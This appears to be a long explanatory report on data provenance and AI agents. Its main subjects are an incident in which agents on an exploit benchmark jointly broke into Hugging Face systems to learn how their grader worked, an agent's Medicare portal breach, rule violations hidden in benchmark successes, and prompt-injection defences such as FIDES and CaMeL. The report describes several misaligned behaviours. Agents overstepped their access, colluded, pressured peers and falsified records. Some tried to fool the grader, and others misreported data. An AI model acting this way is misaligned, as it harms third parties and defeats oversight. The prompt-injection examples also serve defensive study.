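The agents' idea of poisoning was stricter than the American "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule, which has exceptions, such as one for evidence from an independent source. The agents assumed that once an agent had seen its flag, its result could never be legitimate, even if it found the flag again through the permitted flaw. This makes some sense for a test of skill, since an agent that knows the answer can convincingly pretend to discover it.

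But permanently denying credit to an agent that has seen the answer also removes its reason to behave well afterwards. Some of the agents' experiments on the grader risked ruining the run of the agent that carried them out, so the organizers recruited agents that had little to lose. One recruit promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to go ahead, arguing that the recruit was already poisoned and would lose no "scoring value". A different agent, which had most of its budget left, agreed to sacrifice its run because its prospects were "maybe already near zero". If a grader gave some credit to an agent that admitted it had seen the answer, the agent would still have a reason to protect its run.

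The imagined check also gave the agents a motive to deceive. If they had known that only the flag counted, they would probably have submitted it and left Hugging Face alone. Judging AI systems by their methods can therefore encourage deception, much as the exclusionary rule led some Chicago narcotics officers to lie in court. Graders should still consider the method, because otherwise OpenAI would reward agents for answers that show nothing about their ability. But the check has to be hard to fool, and an agent with an impossible task needs some acceptable way to stop.

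### What the agents wanted, and which ones refused

OpenAI says that agents trying to look up solutions online were a primary driver of the incident, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. They had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60%, and the solutions or records were for about 30%.

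The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives are hard to tell apart, since an agent might read another's attempt to learn how the grader had treated that attempt. The accounts also differ less than they first appear to, because OpenAI reports that theories about the grader led many agents to continue working for days after they had the flag.

An agent that steals an answer key is trying to get a correct result, regardless of its source. An agent that already has the answer and breaks in to learn how to disguise its source does take provenance into account, but only to fake it. The difference matters because locking up the answer key would stop only the first agent.

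Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it. OpenAI quotes a few that declined, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and said, "We won't." Wijk and colleagues found that such objections rarely changed what an agent did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

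The agents' objections were also sometimes inconsistent. One agent proposed to the others that it use an email account it had found on a compromised system to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get information. The agent that objected appears to be the same one that found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the group.

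The evidence about the agents' reasoning also has a provenance problem. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They warn that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. They checked some of its work by hand, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain than their account of what the agents did.

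### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, another OpenAI agent took data that somebody might want to use while it was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the company's statement that the exposure involved aggregate data and file names.

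Like the hospital's salary table, the public figures have an independent source, so a researcher can download them again properly and use them.

The non-public figures are harder to judge. They came from the government's own system, so there is no special reason to doubt them, and because they are aggregates, using them would not expose a patient the way the Ashley Madison records could expose a customer. But the agency had not published them and was entitled to refuse a request for them. Anyone could have made that request, so the figures fail the first condition Ienca and Vayena proposed for using hacked data, that researchers cannot get the information another way. The reasonable course is to leave the figures out of the research and any training data, keep one copy for investigators, and let the agency decide about anything further. If the agent's conclusions relied on the figures, an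 agent that has never seen them should redo the work.

OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but the company did not email the agency until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. Until then, the agency could not decide how to respond, and anyone who read the agent's findings could have relied on the data without knowing where it came from.

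### How often a success hides a violation

Most broken rules are much less dramatic than these. The stricter grading by Cao and colleagues rejected 27% to 78% of the successes on customer-service tasks. It multiplies an agent's ordinary score on a task, which is 1 or 0, by another 1 or 0 for each of their six requirements, so a single violation reduces the result to 0.

Excluding successes that involved a violation lowers an agent's score more when the agent has to succeed repeatedly. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times. GPT-5 reached the correct outcome all four times on 58% of the shop tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%. The figure fell from 31% to 4% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and from 46% to 3% for Mistral-Large-3. On the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was doing something the policy did not allow, while Mistral-Large-3 most often misreported data, for example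 by inventing flight details.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model check the agent's record against them. In one of the paper's examples, a customer with seven flight bookings asks an agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two and gets a perfect score on the benchmark. AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100, partly because the agent wrote to the customer and used a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade, and because it never checked that the cancellations had gone through.

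Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score in 58 runs, but 48 of them contained at least one violation. The most common violation was writing a message and using a tool together, which made up 449 of the 723 instances recorded for that model. Other violations were more serious, such as the seven times OpenAI's o4-mini changed something in a customer's account without first verifying who the customer was.

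Reading the record of an agent's actions can also show that its score was too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the same kind of airline tasks that Cao and colleagues used and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate the agents' reliability by nearly 50%. They also collected cases in which records revealed inflated scores, where agents had, for example, found the answers to security challenges on blogs or copied the real fix for a bug from the project's history.

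The models in these experiments are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The rates also come from simulated customer service, and Sharma and colleagues say it is not yet known whether agents that write software or do research break rules as often.

### Whether the score depended on the answer

A record can show that an agent saw a leaked answer, but not that the agent needed it. The agent might have solved the problem anyway. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, devised an experiment called AcquaBench to separate the two possibilities. They gave each model the same questions under three conditions:

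- CLEAN: the model can search only the material that the benchmark means it to have.
- GOLD: the material also includes a source that gives the correct answer.
- SHAM: the material includes the same source with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. Under CLEAN, a model wrongly named Resnais and two other people. Under GOLD, it found a sentence naming Alain Robbe-Grillet and answered correctly. Under SHAM, it repeated the false name that Luo and Peng had put in the same sentence.

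Subtracting the CLEAN score from the GOLD score gives the total benefit of having the correct answer available, which could include some benefit from simply having another document to read. Subtracting the SHAM score from the GOLD score removes that extra benefit, because the two conditions differ only in whether the planted answer is right.

| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus CLEAN | GOLD minus SHAM |
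|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points |

The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with a correct planted answer (GOLD) than with a false one (SHAM), which shows that their success depended on the planted answer. This gap overstates how much a leaked answer helps, because the false answers also lowered scores. Llama scored 8 points lower under SHAM than with no planted answer (CLEAN), so the correct answer accounts for only 18 points of its 26-point gap.

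A leak can also hide a real difference between models. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 5 points under CLEAN, but under GOLD the smaller model led by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. Someone choosing between them by GOLD scores couldn't tell that the larger one was better at finding answers for itself.

Leaks are also hard to spot from the record alone. Luo and Peng tried a simple detector that looks for a single source containing most of the words in both the question and the model's answer. It worked well when one source gave the whole answer. When they split the answer between two sources, neither of which was enough alone, the detector did worse than chance, even though the models still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher under GOLD than under SHAM.

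The experiment has clear limits. The main results come from 135 questions from one Wikipedia-based benchmark, and the selection favoured short answers. The models are small and date from 2024, and a stronger model might solve more of the questions unaided or reject a planted sentence more often. The researchers placed the answer where an ordinary search would find it, so the results show how much a leaked answer can inflate a score, not how often agents look for one.

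The manager with the $84,000 figure could still use this method by giving an agent a test copy of the hospital's files, changing the number in the private payroll summary, and seeing whether the agent's answer changed. This would show whether the agent relied on the file, but not whether opening it was wrong, since an agent that opens the file and then uses the public table has still broken the rule.

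### Whether a good result should count anyway

One could argue that if most violations are as harmless as combining a message with a tool call, graders should ignore them and reward the result. Sharma and colleagues take this argument seriously. In some runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped a calculator that its instructions required and did the sum itself, in one case correctly adding $248 and $259 to get $507. The researchers acknowledge that this might seem desirable because it saves time. They attribute the difficulty of judging such cases partly to developers, who write long instructions without saying which rules are mandatory and which are advice. They also warn that developers will stop paying attention to a tool that reports every lapse of style alongside every security breach.

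Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their multiplication makes an invented baggage policy as disqualifying as an unauthorized refund, and they suggest weighting violations by risk in future. Until someone does this, a figure such as 78% shows what share of successes broke at least one rule, but not what share a company should reject.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that outcomes alone are not enough, because some dangers don't show up in them. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same output as one that never considered it. They also cite a finding that software project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass a popular coding benchmark. But neither example shows that a harmless violation should count against a good result, since the first concerns a thought rather than a broken rule and the second concerns a benchmark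 that measures the outcome poorly.

The general reasons for caring about provenance better distinguish trivial violations from serious ones. Writing to a customer while using a tool makes the result no less reliable and wrongs nobody. Skipping the calculator makes the sum less reliable, but anyone can fix that by checking the sum. Skipping the identity check is more serious because the customer was owed that protection, even if the caller really was the customer, and the next caller may be a thief. Since the result was good in all three cases, it cannot explain the difference between them.

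Small violations may also be weak evidence of larger problems. In the AgentPex data, runs that failed their task scored an average of 56.9 out of 100 for following the rules on how to respond, compared with 70.2 for runs that succeeded. Checking a run cost about two cents, so a company could afford to check every run and act on only a few.

Good work can still be used when the agent loses marks for its method. The airline customer's bookings, for example, can stay cancelled. The marks matter most in training, because rewarding a model for cheating can make it misbehave in other ways too.

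### Grading the route and rewarding an honest stop

OpenAI had rewarded some of the conduct that led to the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a training task that asked an agent to recreate a program. The agent exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings this way more and more often during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

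The company says it is now making wider use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders also reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Rewarding a model for stopping may matter as much as checking its methods. Suppose a task is impossible, and a grader gives 1 point for an apparent success and 0 for anything else, including an honest report that the task cannot be done. Cheating then scores higher on average than honesty, even if the grader catches 99 cheats out of 100. If the honest report gets 0.3 points, cheating scores higher on average only if the grader misses more than 30% of cheats.

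However, an agent with less than a 30% chance of solving a hard but solvable task would now do better by calling it impossible. OpenAI can avoid this by rewarding such reports only when they are correct, but it then has to know which tasks are broken. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Some of those tasks may have been very difficult rather than broken.

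Developers also address the problem in their written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models that work on their own to stay within an agreed scope, which includes limits on side effects and points at which they must stop and ask. When Claude meets an obstacle such as a failed test or a denied permission, Anthropic's constitution asks it to guard against motivated reasoning in favour of cheating, and to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard does not apply. Claude may report that it cannot see how to do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than subverting a standard to finish it.

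Under either set of rules, the agents in July should have stopped. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had released to the public, took part in the attack, so having such rules is not enough. The instructions and software a model runs with also seem to matter a great deal. When OpenAI later repeated the test with those that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

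One agent had decided that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and went ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which requires them to keep track of who sent each message.

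## Agents that label each input by its source

Developers can train a model to track who sent each message, or they can have ordinary software do it. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents in which a program labels each piece of data with its source and permitted uses. The program checks the label before the agent does anything consequential.

These agents label inputs by source mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which someone plants text to direct an agent that will read it. The text can be in a web page, an email or a message from another agent. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a case called EchoLeak, in which one email made Microsoft's Copilot leak files.

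Suppose the owner of a small company tells an agent to pay this month's invoice from Hartley Plumbing. The agent finds an email with a bill for $2,400, a note that Hartley has changed banks, and a new account number. The company's own supplier list still has the old number. Businesses do change banks, so the email may be genuine, but a thief could also have written it.

### Why reading the text is not enough

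A filter for malicious text will catch crude attacks, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that newer attacks resemble the tricks of human con artists, so spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It reproduces a 2025 email that poses as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and states that the reader's AI assistant is fully authorized to submit an employee's name and address to an outside "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing.

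Even a perfect reader could not tell from the email alone whether the Hartley request is genuine, because a thief could copy an honest change-of-bank notice word for word and replace only the account number. Popper would have the agent ring the plumber instead of studying the message. That is good advice, but the agent first has to recognize that the account number in the email needs checking and the one on the supplier list does not, because they came from different sources.

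Training helps models resist prompt injection, and OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attacks got past a combination of two trained defences every time, and past 12 other defences with similar ease. The software developer Simon Willison considers even 99% detection a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1% (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

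### How the labels combine

The labelling systems adapt information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's version, FIDES. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have written or altered the data, and "trusted" otherwise. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

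Programmers call this method taint tracking, but "tainted" here means that an input is untrusted, not that anyone did something wrong. A genuine email from Hartley gets the same label as a forged one.

When the agent computes a value z from two others, x and y, the new value takes the stricter of their labels:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here ℓ(x) means the label of x, and ⊔, called the join, gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as both of the labels it combines. For integrity, T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. For confidentiality, only people who may read both x and y may read z. For example, if the owner and the bookkeeper may read the invoices, and the owner and the personnel manager may read the payroll, only the owner may read a report based on both.

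Suppose the company has a rule that the agent may make a payment only if the account number is trusted. The labels then develop as follows:

| Step | Data | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks the agent to pay Hartley | The request | T |
| The agent fetches the email | The email's text | U |
| A second model extracts the details | $2,400 and the new account number | U |
| The agent prepares the payment | The request combined with the details | T ⊔ U = U |
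| The software checks the rule | The account number must be T but is U | The payment stops |

The software then blocks the payment or asks the owner. If Hartley had not changed banks, the email and the supplier list would contain the same number, but the software would still stop a payment that used the email's copy and allow one that used the list's. It can't check whether a number is right, so it relies on the fact that outsiders can't edit the list.

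### CaMeL and FIDES

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models so that the one planning it never reads untrusted text, such as an email. The planning model can use tools but receives only a placeholder for the text. The second model reads the text but has no tools, so a hidden instruction to send files to a stranger reaches only a model that can't send anything.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design, and the Hartley email would get through it. The planning model never reads the email, but it still pays whatever account number the second model extracts from it. The researchers' system, CaMeL (2025), has the planning model turn the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside data. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which data each value came from, so at the payment step it can trace the account number to the email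 and apply the company's rule.

In CaMeL, the plan cannot change in response to what the agent finds. FIDES is more flexible. Its planning model can have the second model answer a narrow question, such as whether the email contains new bank details. The answer is still untrusted, but a yes or no leaves an attacker very little room for instructions, so a rule may let the agent act on it. The planning model can also read the whole email, but everything it does afterwards is labeled U.

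Both labels have gaps. If the agent writes to a supplier only when the company's bank balance is high, the supplier can learn something about the balance just from receiving a message. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent this. They think preventing it would bar the agent from almost any publicly visible action after it had read something confidential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that the guarantee is weakest here, because leaks through an agent's choices can be made efficient.

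### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with planted attacks, set in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none against FIDES with its rules on.

That zero is partly due to the setup. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real company has to decide what to distrust before anyone attacks. They also left out attacks that only distort text. For example, an email could still make the second model produce an empty summary.

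The rules also stopped a lot of honest work. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing one placeholder with another, and FIDES did better with the stronger model o1. But many of the banking failures were intended. Those tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and once the agent had read it, FIDES stopped the agent from scheduling a payment, whether a bill in the file was genuine or forged.

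Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, think this comparison understates the benefit of the labels. Agents in everyday use usually ask a person to approve each consequential action, so they measured how many tasks an agent can complete without asking. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks without needing approval, FIDES completed 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1%. PRUDENTIA gives the planning model information about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them.

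PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The attacks diverted ordinary agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, and it needed no approvals. However, the assigned tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent did not need to read the planted text.

### When everything becomes untrusted

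Suppose the planning model does read Hartley's email, and the owner then asks it to pay a different supplier from the company's own list. The software blocks this payment too, because it can't rule out that the email influenced the agent's choices. Any data combined with an untrusted value also becomes untrusted, so restrictions accumulate as the agent works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it can make an agent unusable. In an ordinary program, each variable can have its own label. Language models make the problem worse because they read text from many sources as a single stream, and any part of that stream might affect any part of the answer.

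One remedy is to estimate which inputs influenced the result. Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 method that finds the messages that influence a model's answer, regenerates the answer from those alone, and ignores the labels of the rest. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) covers newer systems, including Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive details of an action, such as the account number in the Hartley case.

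A person can also mark untrusted input as trusted, which security researchers call endorsement. The owner could ring Hartley on the number in the supplier list, confirm the change of bank and mark the new account number as trusted. PRUDENTIA can prompt its user to endorse a whole document, so if an email contains ten jobs for the agent, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But an owner who endorses Hartley's email because the bill looks right also endorses the account number. People who see many such requests tend to approve them without thinking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* still recommends that a person approve every payment.

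Lifting a confidentiality label is called declassification. PRUDENTIA has no blanket declassification, because whether private information should be released depends on the situation. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes an automated checker for data being sent to an unknown recipient. The checker compares the outgoing message with every private record that might have contributed to it, so it can detect a paraphrase or a coded reference. But it works from a written prompt, so it reintroduces the kind of fallible judgment that labels were meant to avoid.

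Unlike taint under the law's idea of attenuation, labels do not weaken with time or distance. An account number copied from the email through ten spreadsheets remains untrusted, much as Mukherjee and Chang would treat a model five generations removed from an infringing one. Endorsement resembles the intervening acts that courts recognize, since a person's free decision breaks the link. But the owner's phone call also provides new evidence that the number is right, whereas Wong Sun's voluntary return did not make his statement more accurate. Using the number from the supplier list is more like relying on an independent source.

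### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic also address the source of instructions in their written rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives authority to instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless one of those three delegates it to them. In one example, a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. The model should summarize the article and ask whether the user wants it to search and forward the emails.

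A user who tells an agent to follow the instructions on a company web page delegates authority to that page. But if the page directs the agent to turn off two-factor authentication, the agent should check with the user first, because someone may have tampered with the page. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers.

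Anthropic uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should act on, namely Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and end users. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information rather than commands.

These rules might not prevent the loss of the $2,400. The owner has already told the agent to pay, so the thief's email only has to supply a false account number, without giving a command. The agent may then use that number while following the owner's instruction. The *Model Spec* tells models to consider how trustworthy the other party is before they use a tool, and a careful model might notice the change of bank. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. With the right rule in place, FIDES stops the payment whether or not the model notices the change.

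### A label for permission

Integrity labels serve the evidence reason by keeping an agent from relying on data that an outsider could have falsified. They do not show whether anyone was wronged when the agent or its user got the data. For example, FIDES could reasonably treat the private payroll summary as trusted because the hospital's own staff compiled it, however the agent or its user got it.

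Confidentiality labels come closer to recording the hospital's wishes. If the summary listed its permitted readers and the manager was not among them, the software could refuse to pass on the $84,000 figure. But such a label is easily lost when someone steals the data. Costa and colleagues treat anything from the public web as public and untrusted, so the Ashley Madison records would get the same label as an ordinary blog post once hackers had posted them online. If a researcher then verified and endorsed the records, their label would change to public and trusted, the least restricted in the system.

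FIDES and PRUDENTIA also assume that the planning model is trustworthy. They protect an agent from outsiders, but they are not designed to handle an agent that decides to break into a system.

A label for unauthorized access would have to record which credentials the agent used, who issued them and for what purpose. Software outside the agent's control would have to write the label, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify their own records. For data from another organization, Singh and colleagues suggest also recording when and from whom the recipient got the data, the basis on which that organization shared them, and any conditions on their use.

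Permissions could combine in the same way as lists of readers:

uses(z) = uses(x) ∩ uses(y)

The symbol ∩ means that only the uses permitted for both x and y remain. If the hospital allows one file to be used for payroll and audits, and another for audits and research, an answer based on both could be used only for audits. But most web pages come with no record of permission. Software that forbade material with an unknown history would restrict nearly everything, while software that permitted it would give agents and their users little reason to find out more, like the security services that did not ask how foreign agencies got their information. A strict version would also repeat the problem Wilf-Townsend sees in model deletion, because one stolen file among thousands could make a whole answer unusable.

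The power to remove the label would also have to belong to someone else. The owner can call Hartley and decide that an account number is reliable, but the manager cannot consent for the hospital to the use of its payroll file.

Even a complete record would not always settle which label to apply. Software could record that Meta downloaded a novel from LibGen without a licence, but Judges Alsup and Chhabria would probably still disagree about whether to label the copy unauthorized.

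## AI judges that rate the same text differently when its author changes

FIDES applies a fixed rule to each source label. When a language model reads the label instead, the label can affect judgments to which it is irrelevant. This matters because people now use models to grade essays, screen job applications and review research. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports that leading economics journals began using an AI tool this year to check papers before publication.

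### The same statement from a Chinese author

Experiments on AI judges usually keep a text the same and change only its stated author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, such as vaccine mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author. The others credited the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

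With no author named, the average agreement rating was above 90 out of 100 for every pairing of writer and judge. All four models agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On international politics, ratings fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, which could have been chance. Attributing a statement to a language model had much less effect, lowering three models' ratings by less than one point and slightly raising o3-mini's.

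The models' explanations help show what went wrong. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was Chinese, on the assumption that a Chinese person would accept Beijing's position. Grok 2's rating of a proposal for universal public healthcare fell from 95 to 0 when the author was American, because the proposal did not fit the American system. An unexpected opinion is at most a reason to doubt the author label, which was false in both cases, and does not justify rejecting the argument.

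The experiment shows that a name alone can change a rating. University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of the study, also treats the ratings without a named author as unbiased, which the experiment does not show. The models were rating paragraphs that they or similar models had written when asked for "the right position" on a topic, so it is not surprising that they agreed, and they could all share a bias.

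Popov's results suggest that the problem persists in newer models, though the average effects are small. He gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon four documents he had written and asked them to score the writing from 0 to 10. Only the filename varied. On average, "Document_from_Chen" scored about 0.05 lower than "Document_from_Sergey" with Claude and Gemini, and no lower with GPT. Some differences on individual documents were larger. Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 higher under Chen's name and a book extract 0.35 lower. Popov asked about writing quality instead of political agreement, so his smaller averages do not show that models have become less biased since 2025.

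### Human, AI and prestigious authors

Judges can also favour human authors over AI ones. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people and 13 models passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, alongside GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. They asked which passage better matched each style. Models chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when the labels were swapped, a difference of 34.3 percentage points. For people the difference was 13.7 points. The models' preference was about as strong when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame does not explain it.

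One of the styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, here "e". GPT-4's version contained nine of them, which any judge could have found by counting. The samples were small, but models chose this version in 11 of 38 trials when it was labeled correctly and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People became less likely to choose it when it had the human label.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source cues biased people more than they biased models in judgments of fallacious arguments.

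Prestige also influences AI reviewers. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) changed a paper's author details and found that AI reviews strongly favoured highly ranked institutions. An author's seniority and publication record could also tip the decision on a borderline paper. Models may have learned this bias from people. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) describes studies in which human reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous authors and top universities, though the size of the effect varied between fields.

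### Good evidence that models underuse

Ignoring every source would not solve the problem, because some facts about a source are good evidence. Suppose one source was right in seven of its last eight reports and another in four of its last eight, and they disagree about which of two things happened. If we take the records at face value, treat the reports as independent and start from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

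(7/8 × 4/8) / (1/8 × 4/8) = 7

The odds favour the better source 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%. A judge that always picks the likelier answer should therefore change its choice whenever the two records are swapped.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested this swap on 13 models. The table shows how much the swap changed the percentage of times each model chose a given answer.

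| Model | Identified the better source | Change after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Some models could therefore identify the source with the better record but gave that record little weight. Another Qwen model's answers shifted by 0.7 points when the records were swapped, but by 43.7 points when the reports were reordered. Zhang and colleagues do not call either answer correct, since nothing in the scenario settles the dispute. A record of eight reports is short, but it is still a better guide than the order of the text.

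Telling a model how to use the evidence can help. When the researchers restated the facts in an organized form and added a rule for weighing them, the effect of the swap rose from 1.0 to 64.4 points in one Qwen model and from 4.6 to 65.0 in another. A smaller Qwen model barely responded.

Models can also give too much weight to the appearance of rigour. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide. For a sample of 2,400 with about 75% of customers staying, it should have been about 3.5 points wide. All six models caught this error at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim alone. In the discussions, however, impossible statistics gave a source about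 74% as much extra influence as valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one such interval suspicious but still decided to give the source significant weight.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They conclude that this made models more sceptical of all statistics, including valid ones. But their figures show that some models distinguished between valid and impossible statistics better than this suggests. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means adopting the source's estimate, GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. In practice, though, nobody would know in advance which errors to list.

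The same difficulties affect systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that such systems treated all documents as equally valid when given no information about the publishers. Adding that information improved fact-checking, though not equally for every model.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people and places. Most models preferred a government source to a newspaper, and preferred both to a private person or a social media user. But when a table from one social media user appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's. When two users shared a single copy of the table, the models still preferred the government's. They were responding to repeated text more than to the number of sources behind it. A prompt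 warning against repetition helped only partly. Training one small model further worked better, reducing the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

### When a source should count

A source's track record is a legitimate reason to believe a claim if that record covers claims of the same kind. A bookkeeper who is reliable about invoices may know nothing about medicine. How much the track record should count also depends on whether the judge can check the content. After a good check, the source adds no further evidence. Most of the stronger models in Zhang and colleagues' study answered correctly at least 97% of the time once a trusted record settled the question. If nobody can check a claim, the source's track record may be the best evidence available.

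The word "expert" is only a rough substitute for such a record. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models changed their answers more when a suggestion was attributed to human experts than when the same suggestion was attributed to friends or other models. The suggestions were uninformative on average, so the expert label made good ones more helpful and bad ones more harmful. A model with no other information could reasonably listen to experts, but should give the label much less weight when it can work out the answer itself.

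A judge should ignore the author's nationality when assessing the argument about Taiwan, because the whole argument is on the page. When nobody can check a claim, nationality might be evidence of something relevant, such as whether a witness understood a conversation in Chinese. The judge should then ask whether the witness speaks Chinese.

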